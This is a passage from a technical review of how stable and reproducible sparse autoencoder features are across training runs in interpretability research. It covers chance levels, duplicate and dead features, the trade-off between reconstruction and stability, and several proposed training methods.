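It isn't surprising that the constraint failed to force agreement in this experiment, because the mean activation had been subtracted first. In the example with three centroids, subtracting their mean gives (1.33, −2.67), (−2.67, 1.33) and (1.33, 1.33). The triangle they form surrounds the origin, so a weighted average can now point in any direction. The same is true in 768 dimensions if the centroids surround the origin. The constraint then limits only the length of a direction vector, and larger feature strengths can make up for that.

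The experiments have several limits, most of which Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge. They used one class of images, one layer of one language model, and only the settings from the reference code. Longer training might change the ranking. The random start may also have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. If the random weights were spread over many centroids, the centroids would nearly cancel and leave very short directions. The flat line at zero is also hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.170 in the table, although the two experiments used different text and amounts of training.

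In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung also propose a competing way to make SAEs more stable. Their ablation is still convincing on the narrower point that the original comparison cannot show that the constraint stabilizes anything. They make no claim about the archetypal method's other benefits, such as better object detection. Fel and colleagues tested whether single features could detect each object in collages of four, and on DINOv2, archetypal features were 95% accurate, compared with 81% for TopK.

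Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the critique. In September 2026, their blog post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), contained no response to it.

One could reasonably count the shared start as part of the method, because similar features help anyone who wants to reuse feature labels after retraining, whatever makes them similar. But a TopK SAE with the same start provides more of this benefit, and neither method gives independent evidence that the features are real.

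Methods without a random start raise the same issue. *DUNE* (2026) proposes decomposing the neurons of a vision model without random initialization, and tests the method's stability by repeating the construction three times on identical inputs. This checks whether the clustering step is repeatable, but researchers would have to change the data sample to find out whether the data determine the result.

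### When unrelated features have a common component

Two directions that share a large component have a high cosine similarity even if their other components are unrelated. The mean activation can be such a component. If it is far from zero, every centroid contains it, and so does every direction that starts at a centroid.

Brzozowski and Chung measured this by averaging the cosine similarity over pairs of different centroids. On Pythia 160M, the average was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean activation and 0.002 afterwards. On DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to about zero.

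The effect on the chance level can be large. Suppose that two dictionaries of 4,096 features are unrelated except that every direction has the same cosine with the mean. An average similarity of 0.362 then implies that this cosine is 0.60. Without the common component, the best of 4,096 matches in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15. With it, the best match scores about

$$0.362 + (1 - 0.362) \times 0.15 = 0.46.$$

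A mean similarity of 0.5 would therefore be barely above chance. Matches above the usual threshold of 0.7 would still be rare, and would become common only if unrelated features had an average similarity of about 0.65. So the mean activation can distort a modest score, but it can't by itself produce a score of 0.927.

It is unclear whether this problem affected the original results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which would remove the problem. But Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying library. The notebook's numbers must therefore come from uncentred activations, though the paper's numbers may come from standardized ones.

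The paper also reports the stable rank of each dictionary, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This is 5.9 for the archetypal SAE and 141.6 for TopK, so a single direction accounts for 17% (1/5.9) of the archetypal dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues interpret a low stable rank as a sign of useful structure, but it could also come from a component that most of the dictionary's directions share.

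Subtracting the mean before clustering is enough to fix the problem. Brzozowski and Chung advise against also dividing by the standard deviation in language models, because the result depends on the coordinate system, which is arbitrary for the residual stream. For a finished dictionary, researchers can check for a common component by averaging the cosine between pairs of different features. If the average is well above zero, they should include the same component in the random dictionaries they use to estimate the chance level.

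Converting a mean similarity into a number of features also depends on the chance level. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues say that a stability of 0.4 or 0.5 means that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. Their TopK score is 0.542. If each feature either returns exactly or has only a chance match, that score means that about 47% of the features return when the chance level is 0.14, but only 24% when it is 0.40, which a common component like the one on DINOv2 would produce. The score would also be 0.542 if every feature came back with that similarity, in which case none would have returned in any useful sense.

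### Duplicates, dead features and averages

Duplicate features can raise the mean similarity between runs without making the dictionary more reproducible. Suppose two runs each produce 100 features, of which 75 are copies of a single direction that both runs found and the other 25 match at 0.40. The mean similarity is 0.85. If each run keeps only one copy, the mean falls to 0.42. One-to-one matching doesn't prevent this, because each copy in one run can be paired with a different copy in the other.

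*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a method that replaces the encoder with an iterative search for the best strengths. On the image model CLIP, with dictionaries of 12,288 features, the simplest version of the method had a mean similarity of 0.84 between runs. But about 9,300 of the features were duplicates, and only 25% of the dictionary was usable (neither dead nor duplicated). The full method, which penalises similar features that are active together, had a lower mean similarity of 0.78 but only one duplicate. Anyone who chose between them by stability alone would pick the dictionary with far fewer distinct features.

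Dead features can raise or lower a stability score, depending on whether the runs start from the same random directions. If they do, a dead feature that never moves matches itself perfectly. When 20% of features are dead in this way and the others match at 0.60, the mean similarity rises to 0.68. If the runs start from different directions, dead features lower the score, as in the results on Pythia 160M, where the simplest version had about 9,800 dead features and a mean similarity of only 0.29.

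Leaving out dead features, as *DUNE* does, prevents both distortions but can give a high score to a method that learned very little. A dictionary with 16,000 features could score well because its 200 live features respond to very common tokens. Papers should therefore report the number of live, distinct features next to the score.

A quality score that barely changes between runs also doesn't show that the features are stable. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on artificial data with three seeds. For each true feature, they found the most similar learned direction and counted the feature as recovered if the similarity passed a threshold. The average similarity differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds, yet 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds and not with others.

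Gains on some features had almost exactly cancelled losses on others. Some of the changes may have been small movements across the threshold, and the experiment did not involve a language model. But the same cancellation could happen with explained variance or any other average, so a small error bar across seeds gives little information about individual features.

### Matching directions that activate on different tokens

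Most stability scores ignore the encoder, so Choi and colleagues also report a second score, the correlation between the strengths of matched features. They compared their method with six types of SAE on two vision models and two language models. The improvements they report imply that the six types average about 0.71 for directions and 0.57 for strengths.

One of the six, MP-SAE, selects features one at a time, choosing whichever best explains what is left of the activation. Its directions agreed between runs almost as well as those of the new method, but its strengths agreed much less. Its high score for directions would therefore mislead someone who wanted to use a feature from a second run as a detector.

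Artificial data with 3,072 true features suggest that the encoder causes much of this gap. TopK SAEs found the true directions with a mean similarity of 0.98, but the correlation between learned and true strengths was only 0.86. When Choi and colleagues kept the dictionary and recalculated the strengths with an iterative search, the correlation rose to 0.95. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 0.83 to nearly 0.98. But Nelson and colleagues found that recalculating strengths on a real language model can make runs agree less, so it isn't a general remedy.

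### Errors that every run repeats

If the training objective favours an error, runs from different starting points may stabilize on the same wrong dictionary, and tracking the distance throughout training cannot detect the error.

In the earlier example of an L0 that is too low, the error is lowest if the SAE adds half of feature A's direction to feature B's, whatever the seed. All the runs could therefore learn this mixture and have a stability of 1, although its cosine similarity to the true direction of B is only 0.89. Absorption can move a feature further from the true direction. A feature that merges "starts with L" and "lion" in equal parts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the direction for "lion", and the training objective favors it in every run.

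Separate runs can also miss the same rare features. This does not lower a stability score, because the score covers only the features that the runs learned.

Some evidence suggests that stability usually goes with correctness. Choi and colleagues measured agreement between runs and recovery of the true features on artificial data, across seven methods and 16 settings. The two had a correlation of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for strengths. However, the true directions were drawn at random and the active features were chosen independently, so no concept implied another, and the data lacked the dependence between features that leads to absorption. SAEs that failed in these experiments often learned directions close to random, which lowers stability as well as recovery. The correlations might be much weaker on data that lead every run to the same error.

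To look for repeated errors, researchers need to change something other than the seed, such as L0, the dictionary size or the type of SAE. A direction that still appears after all of these changes is less likely to be an artefact of one objective.

### When the score is too low

A low score can be misleading as well, for example when two runs choose different directions within the same subspace.

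Runs can also divide a concept more or less finely. Choi and colleagues found a ReLU feature for beer bottles in CLIP that had a cosine above 0.7 with five features from their own method. Those five respond to more specific things, including bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and have a cosine of about 0.5 with each other. One-to-one matching could pair only one of them with the ReLU feature, and the other four would have to be matched to other features. This comparison involved two different methods, but two seeds could differ in the same way.

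Choi and colleagues clustered the features of each CLIP dictionary by direction and compared the cluster centres between runs. The differences between methods were smaller for large clusters than for small ones, so some dictionaries with unstable individual features may still have a fairly reproducible overall structure.

Features may also disagree between SAEs even when a result about the network is stable. *PhysSAE* (2026) trains SAEs on neural networks that solve physics equations. Matched features had a mean similarity of only about 0.35 between SAE seeds, but the measured localization of causal effects was stable. The paper concludes that localization is a property of the network rather than of a particular SAE. This evidence is indirect, because localization was stable across seeds of the physics network, while the features differed across seeds of the SAE.

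Rare features can have low stability scores even if they are all real. Suppose a model has 2,000 rare features and each run has room for only a random 80 of them. A rare feature found in one run then reappears in just 4% of other runs, so it counts as unstable under Gerasimov and colleagues' rule. Keeping only the stable features would discard all of the rare ones, whereas pooling 50 runs would find 87% of them.

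Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that less stable directions can be useful. They initialized an SAE with features that reappear in most runs and trained it further. Some of its features then moved to directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

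## The trade-off between faithfulness and stability

Researchers can plot candidate dictionaries by their reconstruction and stability scores. One dictionary dominates another if it scores at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. If only these two scores matter, there is no reason to choose a dominated dictionary. The remaining candidates form a frontier, along which a better score on one measure always comes with a worse score on the other.

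### Matrix factorization and SAEs on a vision model

Fel and colleagues made this plot for four vision models, with several methods at five levels of sparsity each. These are their figures for DINOv2, with 2,000 features per dictionary and about 90% of them inactive at a time:

| Method | Explained variance | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.55 | 0.933 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.925 |
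| ReLU SAE with L1 | 0.84 | 0.710 |
| TopK SAE | 0.895 | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.899 | 0.539 |

Semi-NMF is a version of non-negative matrix factorization that allows negative activations and directions but not negative strengths. Convex NMF also requires each direction to be a weighted average of data points.

Explained variance rises and stability falls with each step down the table, so none of the five methods beats another on both measures. The last step is too small to mean much, so TopK and JumpReLU are effectively tied. Convex NMF finds nearly the same dictionary in every run but leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, while TopK leaves about 10%. The archetypal SAE appears to avoid the trade-off, but all its runs began with the same dictionary.

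The two NMF scores also call for some caution. The stable rank of these dictionaries is only 5 to 7, so their features may have a large component in common. This could raise the chance level from about 0.13 to almost 0.3, which is still far below 0.93. Duplicates are a bigger concern, because the two most similar features in each NMF dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Fel and colleagues report only the most similar pair, so it is hard to tell how many duplicates there are.

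### The same comparison on GPT-2

For language models, the best data come from Gerasimov and colleagues, who measured both scores on the same SAEs. All of these have 16,384 features and use layer 7 of GPT-2:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
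| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

Near an L0 of 60, the ReLU SAE trained with an L1 penalty has the largest number of stable features but the lowest explained variance (0.833). TopK has the fewest stable features and the highest explained variance (0.892), and JumpReLU is in between on both measures, with an explained variance of 0.884. As on DINOv2, the L1 penalty improves stability but worsens reconstruction.

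The explained variance lost per point of stability gained varies a lot along this frontier. Switching from TopK to HierarchicalTopK lowers explained variance by 1.6 percentage points and raises the share of stable features by 19 points. Switching from HierarchicalTopK to ReLU lowers explained variance by another 4.3 points but adds only 9 points of stability.

JumpReLU had slightly fewer active features than TopK in this comparison. Judging by the TopK results at 48 and 64 active features, a TopK SAE with 58 would have an explained variance of about 0.888 and about 54% stable features. With the same number of active features, JumpReLU's explained variance is therefore only about 0.4 percentage points lower than TopK's, and its share of stable features is 8 points higher.

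At an equal explained variance of 0.902, 60% of JumpReLU's features are stable, compared with 50% of TopK's. But JumpReLU uses 93 active features per token instead of 80, so a person interpreting a token has more to read. If we compare only explained variance and stability, every TopK and BatchTopK SAE in the table is dominated by some other SAE. If we also count a lower L0 (fewer active features per token) as an advantage, no other type clearly dominates any of the TopK SAEs. The case for TopK therefore depends on how much we value having fewer active features.

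The 10-point gap is not much larger than the 7-point difference between the paper's two figures for the same kind of TopK SAE. The 29-point gap between ReLU and TopK is much more likely to reflect a real difference.

### What raising k buys

As the number of active features in a TopK SAE rises from 32 to 80, the SAE loses about 3 points of stability for each point of explained variance it gains. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active features leaves fewer equally good ways to divide up the activations.

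JumpReLU loses only about 0.4 points of stability for each point of explained variance it gains as its L0 rises from 29 to 93, compared with about 2 points for ReLU. A dictionary can therefore have more active features without becoming much less stable.

### Is the trade-off necessary?

A construction by Delisle and Tan helps to explain why reconstruction and stability can come apart, and why an L1 penalty might help. Suppose that every activation is a positive multiple $a$ of a single direction $v$, and that an SAE may use two features at a time. One run could learn the directions

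$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. If both features have strength $a / (2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. A second run could do the same with another direction $u'$, perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$. Every cosine similarity between the two runs is then $\cos^2\theta$. With $\theta$ at 80 degrees, this is 0.03, although both runs reconstruct perfectly. Delisle and Tan prove that the similarity can be as close to zero as we like.

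The training objective of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ doesn't distinguish between the two solutions, or between them and a single feature along $v$. An L1 penalty is lower for the single feature, which has strength $a$, than for either of the other solutions, where the two strengths add up to $a / \cos\theta$, or $5.8a$ at 80 degrees. The penalty therefore favours the one solution on which all runs can converge. Real activations have many more directions, but this fits the suggestion by Gerasimov and colleagues that L1 rules out solutions that are otherwise about equally good.

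The same penalty shrinks the strengths, which accounts for some of the lost reconstruction. Researchers could repair this after training by keeping the dictionary and recalculating the strengths, as Bal did on a toy model. The directions would stay the same, and so would any stability score based on them. This would take little compute and would test how much of the trade-off is only shrinkage. On GPT-2, the ReLU SAE with 62 active features leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, and the TopK SAE with 64 leaves 10.8%. Recalculation would have to remove 35% of the ReLU SAE's error to match the TopK SAE, and more if it also reduced the TopK SAE's error.

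Gerasimov and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off in a different way, by building a dictionary from many runs. They went through the features of several SAEs one by one and added each to a pool unless the pool already contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each pooled feature reappears across the source runs, took the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

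The SAE built from the features most likely to reappear explained almost as much variance as a standard TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. A dictionary made from the features least likely to reappear did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and trained on the same 2 million tokens. Among pooled features, the stable ones were therefore also better for reconstruction. The SAE built from the features most likely to reappear scored slightly higher than the standard one on SAEBench's tests of explanations (0.850 vs. 0.818) and of detecting a concept with one feature (0.673 vs. 0.656). It scored lower on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier detects (0.258 vs. 0.269, and 0.090 vs. 0.107).

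By a rough count, pooling features across runs can fill a new dictionary without using any unstable ones. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the average reappearance probability was 0.75 overall, so it must have been about 0.61 for the 38% of features that were neither stable nor unstable. Each run finds only some of these intermediate features, so their total number must be higher than in any one run. They would fill at least 0.38 / 0.61 = 62% of a dictionary, and there are enough stable features to fill the rest.

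But every run already contains nearly all of the stable features, so pooling cannot raise their share much above 55%. This assumes a feature has at most one counterpart per run. Under that assumption, pooling mainly replaces unstable features with moderately stable ones. The result does not show that a dictionary can combine the ReLU SAE's 81% stable share with TopK's reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues note that their result shows the trade-off is avoidable when features come from several trained SAEs, but not that a single training objective could do equally well without worsening reconstruction. Pooling also takes a lot of compute, because each source SAE in their main setup was trained on a billion tokens. And they selected features that reappeared in ordinary runs, so it is unsurprising that the selected features reappear in such runs. A stricter test would be to build two pooled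 dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them.

### Choosing the sparsity by stability

Song and colleagues argue that greater stability need not mean worse features or a worse fit, because stability is highest when $k$ is correct and falls on either side. If $k$ is too large, the SAE can represent the same thing in several similar ways, and each run learns a different one. If $k$ is too small, the SAE has to merge or drop features, and does so differently in each run. One could then train a few SAEs at each $k$ and keep the value with the highest PW-MCC.

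The experiment they cite for this supports a weaker claim. They generated artificial data from 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with $k$ from 2 to 16. The score that peaks at $k = 8$ is similarity to the true features, not similarity between runs. They use similarity between runs as a stand-in for similarity to the true features because the two usually moved together in their other experiments.

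The setting is also an odd choice for this purpose. It has 8 features active in 8 dimensions, so $k$ is twice the limit for the uniqueness theorem the paper relies on. In so few dimensions, even unrelated directions would score about 0.7.

They also advise treating poor reconstruction combined with a high PW-MCC as a warning sign that $k$ is too small. This combination can occur when every run learns the same mixture of features. Stability therefore does not always fall when $k$ is too small, so it may not be enough to identify $k$ on its own.

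Language models have shown little sign of a peak in stability so far. On both Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues found the most stable $k$ at one end of the range they tried, so neither result shows stability falling on both sides. In the GPT-2 table, TopK is most stable at the smallest $k$, so either the correct $k$ for that layer is 32 or less, or stability keeps rising as $k$ becomes too small.

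Low stability with good reconstruction is still useful evidence that $k$ is too large. To rule out a $k$ that is too small, researchers need another check, such as measuring the overlap between decoder directions, which *Sparse but Wrong* proposes. The forum post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* questions the common assumption that any reasonable L0 is as valid as any other. If some values of L0 produce wrong features, researchers should not use some of the dictionaries on the frontier between reconstruction and stability.

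Song and colleagues recommend that people who are unsure of the true value of $k$ set it about 20–50% above their best guess, because recovery fell sharply when $k$ was too low and only gradually when it was too high. Based on the GPT-2 results, following this advice seems to reduce stability, at least for TopK.

### Reconstruction converges first

A dictionary's position on the plot also depends on when training stops. Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20 (epochs are passes through the data), when dictionaries from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73. Liu reports the same pattern in three Pythia models.

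*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, an abstract from an ICML 2026 workshop, describes a similar result for SAEs trained with limited compute on stored activations. Reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was within 1.5% of chance. If chance is 0.30, the similarity was at most about 0.305.

The likely reason is that many dictionaries have almost the same error, as in the construction with $\theta$. Once an SAE reaches one of these dictionaries, changing its directions reduces the loss only slightly, so the directions move slowly. People usually stop training when the loss levels off, which could therefore produce an unstable dictionary that more training would have improved.

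Training length also affects comparisons between methods. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found that BatchTopK runs were less alike than Gated runs early in training and more alike later, so a shorter experiment would have reversed the ranking. BatchTopK was still improving when training ended after 250,000 steps.

### How much data each score needs

Ghosh and colleagues asked a related question about data. They trained four types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, keeping 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations, and compared each SAE with one trained on the full stream. They counted shared features by Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also tests the encoder. Here are some of their results on Gemma, where the loss recovered is for a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features and $k = 80$:

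| Activations | Loss recovered, BatchTopK | Features shared with full run, BatchTopK | Features shared with full run, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 28.9% | 47.3% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | – | – |

The improvement in loss recovered from the smallest run to the full run is larger than it looks, since the share that the SAE fails to recover falls from 2.1% to 1.3%. But most of this improvement comes by 25 million activations, while the share of matched features keeps rising after that.

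At every budget, ReLU SAEs shared more features with the full run than BatchTopK SAEs did. This adds some evidence for the stability of L1 SAEs on Gemma, where Song and colleagues had found TopK more stable. However, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were not compared at the same L0.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data ends up with the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows without limit. The theorem assumes that both runs have the same objective, that their average losses converge to the same values, that training finds the best solution, and that only one set of features achieves it. Most of the debate about stability is about the last two assumptions. The theorem is useful mainly because it implies that if runs still disagree when data are plentiful, at least one assumption must be false.

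The percentages are hard to interpret because it is unclear how long the small runs trained. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations used once last only about 2,400 steps, fewer than the 5,000 over which their setup gradually introduces sparsity. If the small runs did stop that early, the low share of matched features could be due to short training as much as to a lack of data.

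The runs also seem to have had the same starting weights. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). With independent starts, this should happen in fewer than one pair in 10,000. In the first of these pairs, the two features have an average similarity below 0.2 and different explanations, so the match is probably left over from the shared start. The true shares for independent runs may be lower than those in the table, and the ReLU figures could also include dead features that never moved from their starting weights. The conclusion that reconstruction needs less data than stability does not depend on this, because a shared start should make runs more alike.

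### A scoring procedure

These results, together with the ways in which each score can mislead, suggest the following procedure for comparing dictionaries.

1. Fix the model, layer, dictionary size, training text and number of training tokens, and decide which tokens to exclude. Train each type of SAE at several values of L0. Measure L0 on the evaluation text, because it can differ from the training value. When Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 80$ on 5 million unusually diverse activations, only 51 features were active on average in evaluation. Loss recovered was 0.951, compared with 0.979 for random activations and an L0 of 80, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of the data.

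2. Train at least three runs per setting from independent starting weights, and check that their similarity is near chance before the first step. Add a run on a different sample of text. Continue until the similarity between runs levels off, or report that it was still rising.

3. Report the faithfulness scores together: explained variance, with and without any dominant direction, and the next-token loss for the original model, the reconstruction and the ablation baseline. Include an SAE with random directions for comparison, as in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

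4. Report the stability scores next to them: the mean similarity, its chance level, the share of features that match above 0.7, and the correlation between the strengths of matched features on new text. Add the number of live, distinct features. Song and colleagues argue that consistency should be a standard part of SAE evaluation, and the workshop abstract calls for a similar combination, plus a test on known features or a practical task.

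5. Discard any dictionary that another one dominates by more than the variation between runs. State whether L0 counts as a third score.

6. Choose among the rest by purpose, setting a minimum for one score and maximising the other.

People who want to reuse labels, steer a model or remove knowledge from it need features that mean the same thing after retraining. They could set a minimum explained variance and take the most stable dictionary that meets it. Among the GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 of at most 64, that is HierarchicalTopK if the minimum is 0.85 and JumpReLU if it is 0.88. Faithfulness matters more than stability to someone who wants to argue that a model does not represent a concept. People searching for rare concepts would do better to look through the features of several runs than to select for stability.

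It may be tempting to combine the two scores into one number,

$$S = w \cdot \text{explained variance} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{stable share},$$

but the winner depends on a weight that nobody has a good way to choose. Among the GPT-2 SAEs with an L0 near 60, ReLU comes first if $w$ is below about 0.69, HierarchicalTopK if it is between 0.69 and 0.92, and TopK if it is higher. Equal weights do not solve the problem, because the result also depends on how we measure stability. With $w = 0.5$, ReLU wins if we use the share of stable features. If we use the share of features that are not unstable, which is just as reasonable, JumpReLU wins by a narrow margin over HierarchicalTopK.

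A sum also lets perfect stability make up for features that have nothing to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks*, an SAE with random, frozen directions explained 57% of the variance on Gemma 2 2B. If everyone used the same random directions, all of its features would be stable, and its score with equal weights would be 0.785, higher than the 0.707 of the TopK SAE on GPT-2 with 64 active features. A minimum explained variance of 0.85 would exclude the random SAE.

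## Training methods meant to raise stability

Most proposals for making SAEs more stable add a constraint so that training has fewer equally good solutions. Some constrain the encoder, others constrain the similarity or number of the features, and one constrains their order. An older proposal trains several SAEs together and penalises differences between them.

### Correcting or replacing the encoder

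An ordinary SAE learns a feature's encoder and decoder directions separately, so its estimate of the feature's strength may be wrong even when no other feature is active. Suppose the decoder direction is (1, 0), the encoder direction is (0.6, 0.8), and there are no offsets. The activation (5, 0) then gets a strength of 3 instead of 5. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung call the dot product of the two directions, here 0.6, the alignment score. In published SAEs for three language models, they found one group of features with well-aligned directions and another with scores near zero. Features with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a second, larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65).

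Their method, aligned training, forces the score to be 1 for every feature. If $d_i$ has length one and $v_i$ is a vector that training can adjust freely, the encoder direction is

$$g_i = v_i + (1 - v_i \cdot d_i)\, d_i.$$

In the example, this adds 0.4 times (1, 0) to the encoder direction. The result is (1, 0.8), which gives the correct strength of 5. The second component is not constrained, so the encoder can still use it to cancel interference from other features. An older method, weight tying, makes the encoder and decoder directions identical, but it reconstructed activations less well in Brzozowski and Chung's tests.

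They argue that runs diverge partly because the encoder and decoder can rotate independently, and that the constraint prevents this. But the constraint fixes only one number per feature, and an encoder direction on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers. It therefore rules out few dictionaries directly, so if the method makes runs more alike, it probably does so by changing how training proceeds.

Aligned training improved reconstruction for ReLU SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B at all three dictionary sizes and all four sparsity settings. It also cut the share of dead features to almost zero, from about 20% in the smallest ReLU dictionaries.

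The evidence on stability is more limited. The main test used TopK SAEs on Gemma with about 65,000 features and 20 active per token. Aligned runs were more alike throughout training, but the paper shows this only in a plot and gives no numbers in the text. The gap opened early and then widened, so it was presumably absent at the start, as expected if the runs had independent starting weights.

Dead features could explain part of the gap, since they lower the mean similarity of standard SAEs even if the live features are just as stable. *Aligned Training* reports no score for live features alone.

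Choi and colleagues drop the encoder altogether. They suspect that a one-pass encoder's errors in the strengths distort every update to the dictionary and so drive runs apart. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), instead searches for the best strengths for each activation by minimising

$$\tfrac12 \Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

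The search takes 30 steps. ConSDL then keeps the same features active, recalculates their strengths without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, and only then adjusts the dictionary. It also penalises pairs of features that are active together and point in similar directions.

Recalculating the strengths was essential on Pythia 160M. Without it, Choi and colleagues needed a $\lambda$ three times as large as in the full method to reach a similar L0. Most features died, and explained variance was 0.69, compared with 0.93 for the full method. They mention that Pacela and colleagues had earlier also searched for each sample's strengths separately, and found that recovery of the true features got worse as dictionaries grew.

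### How large the ConSDL gains are

The abstract reports that ConSDL improves the consistency of directions by 17.6% and that of strengths by 35.9%. These are gains over the average of six SAE types, which includes some weak ones. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, had a mean direction similarity of only 0.53 between runs. Compared with the best of the six on each measure, the average gains are 1.9% and 13.3%, and they vary by model:

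| Model | Similarity of directions | Gain over best SAE | Correlation of strengths | Gain over best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (vision) | 0.78 | 4.8% | 0.73 | 16.8% |
| DINOv2 (vision) | 0.84 | 1.6% | 0.78 | 14.1% |
| GPT-2 | 0.88 | 2.3% | 0.82 | 9.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.85 | −0.8% | 0.77 | 1.1% |

Each figure averages over three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. The evidence favors ConSDL most clearly on vision models and for strengths. On Pythia, it roughly matches the best SAE on each measure. However, no single SAE type does well on both. MP-SAE, for example, averages 0.82 for directions over the four models but only 0.49 for strengths.

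Training for stability usually makes reconstruction only slightly worse. On GPT-2, with 3,072 features and an L0 of about 64, ConSDL had an explained variance of 0.90, compared with 0.92 for TopK. The largest gaps in the vision results are about five percentage points. On CLIP, with 12,288 features and a similar L0, ConSDL had an explained variance of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for TopK.

The comparison also gives some evidence that an L1 penalty makes SAEs more stable. In the smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, ReLU SAEs, which use this penalty, had direction similarities of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 at an L0 of roughly 32, 64 and 128, while TopK SAEs had 0.83, 0.80 and 0.71. Duplicates probably explain little of this difference, since they made up at most 5% of the ReLU features. On Pythia, feature strengths also correlated better between runs for ReLU than for TopK (0.76 compared with 0.69), which conflicts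 with the ranking that Song and colleagues found on the same model. ConSDL also chooses its active features with an L1 penalty, so some of its advantage over TopK may come from the penalty rather than from the search.

Choi and colleagues also had more freedom in tuning ConSDL and ReLU than in tuning the TopK types, whose L0 is set directly. For ConSDL and ReLU, they considered settings that gave an L0 within 15% of the target and kept the one with the highest product of direction similarity and share of usable features. Direction similarity is also one of the scores they report, so this selection could make both methods look slightly better than they are.

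### Keeping features distinct

Two similar features make it hard to tell which of them is active. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) of Nelson and colleagues addresses this with a penalty on sets of features that tend to be active together. For a set $S$ of $m$ features, the penalty is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{\substack{j \in S \\ j \ne i}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2.$$

The penalty is zero if all the features in the set are perpendicular, and 0.36 for two features with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Because most features are never active together, the dictionary can still contain many more features than dimensions. The method applies the penalty to the $2k$ features with the largest readings on a token, although only $k$ of them become active, because pairs among these features are the most likely to cause confusion.

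The iSAE also allows negative strengths, and this change accounts for all of its gain in direction similarity over TopK. On Pythia 160M, the penalty lowered direction similarity between runs from 0.87 to 0.86. It also lowered the overlap between the sets of active features from 63% to 53%, which was still higher than for TopK. On DINOv2, the penalty raised the overlap from 52% to 59% but again slightly lowered direction similarity.

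The iSAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK. On Pythia, its squared error was 8% higher, and the next-token loss after substitution was 4.00 instead of 3.97. The less stable version with a five-step encoder had 11% less error than TopK. On this evidence, the version with negative strengths and no penalty seems the better choice for someone who wants stable directions.

### Removing spare features

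Spare features let each run represent the same information in a different way. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights:

$$\lambda_w \left( \lVert W_{enc} \rVert^2 + \lVert W_{dec} \rVert^2 \right).$$

This is the L2 version of the penalty; they also tried an L1 version. In most of their experiments, decoder directions have length one, so the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. A feature that contributes little to reconstruction then tends to shrink toward zero. They also start each SAE with its encoder directions equal to its decoder directions, which does not mean that separate runs start from the same weights.

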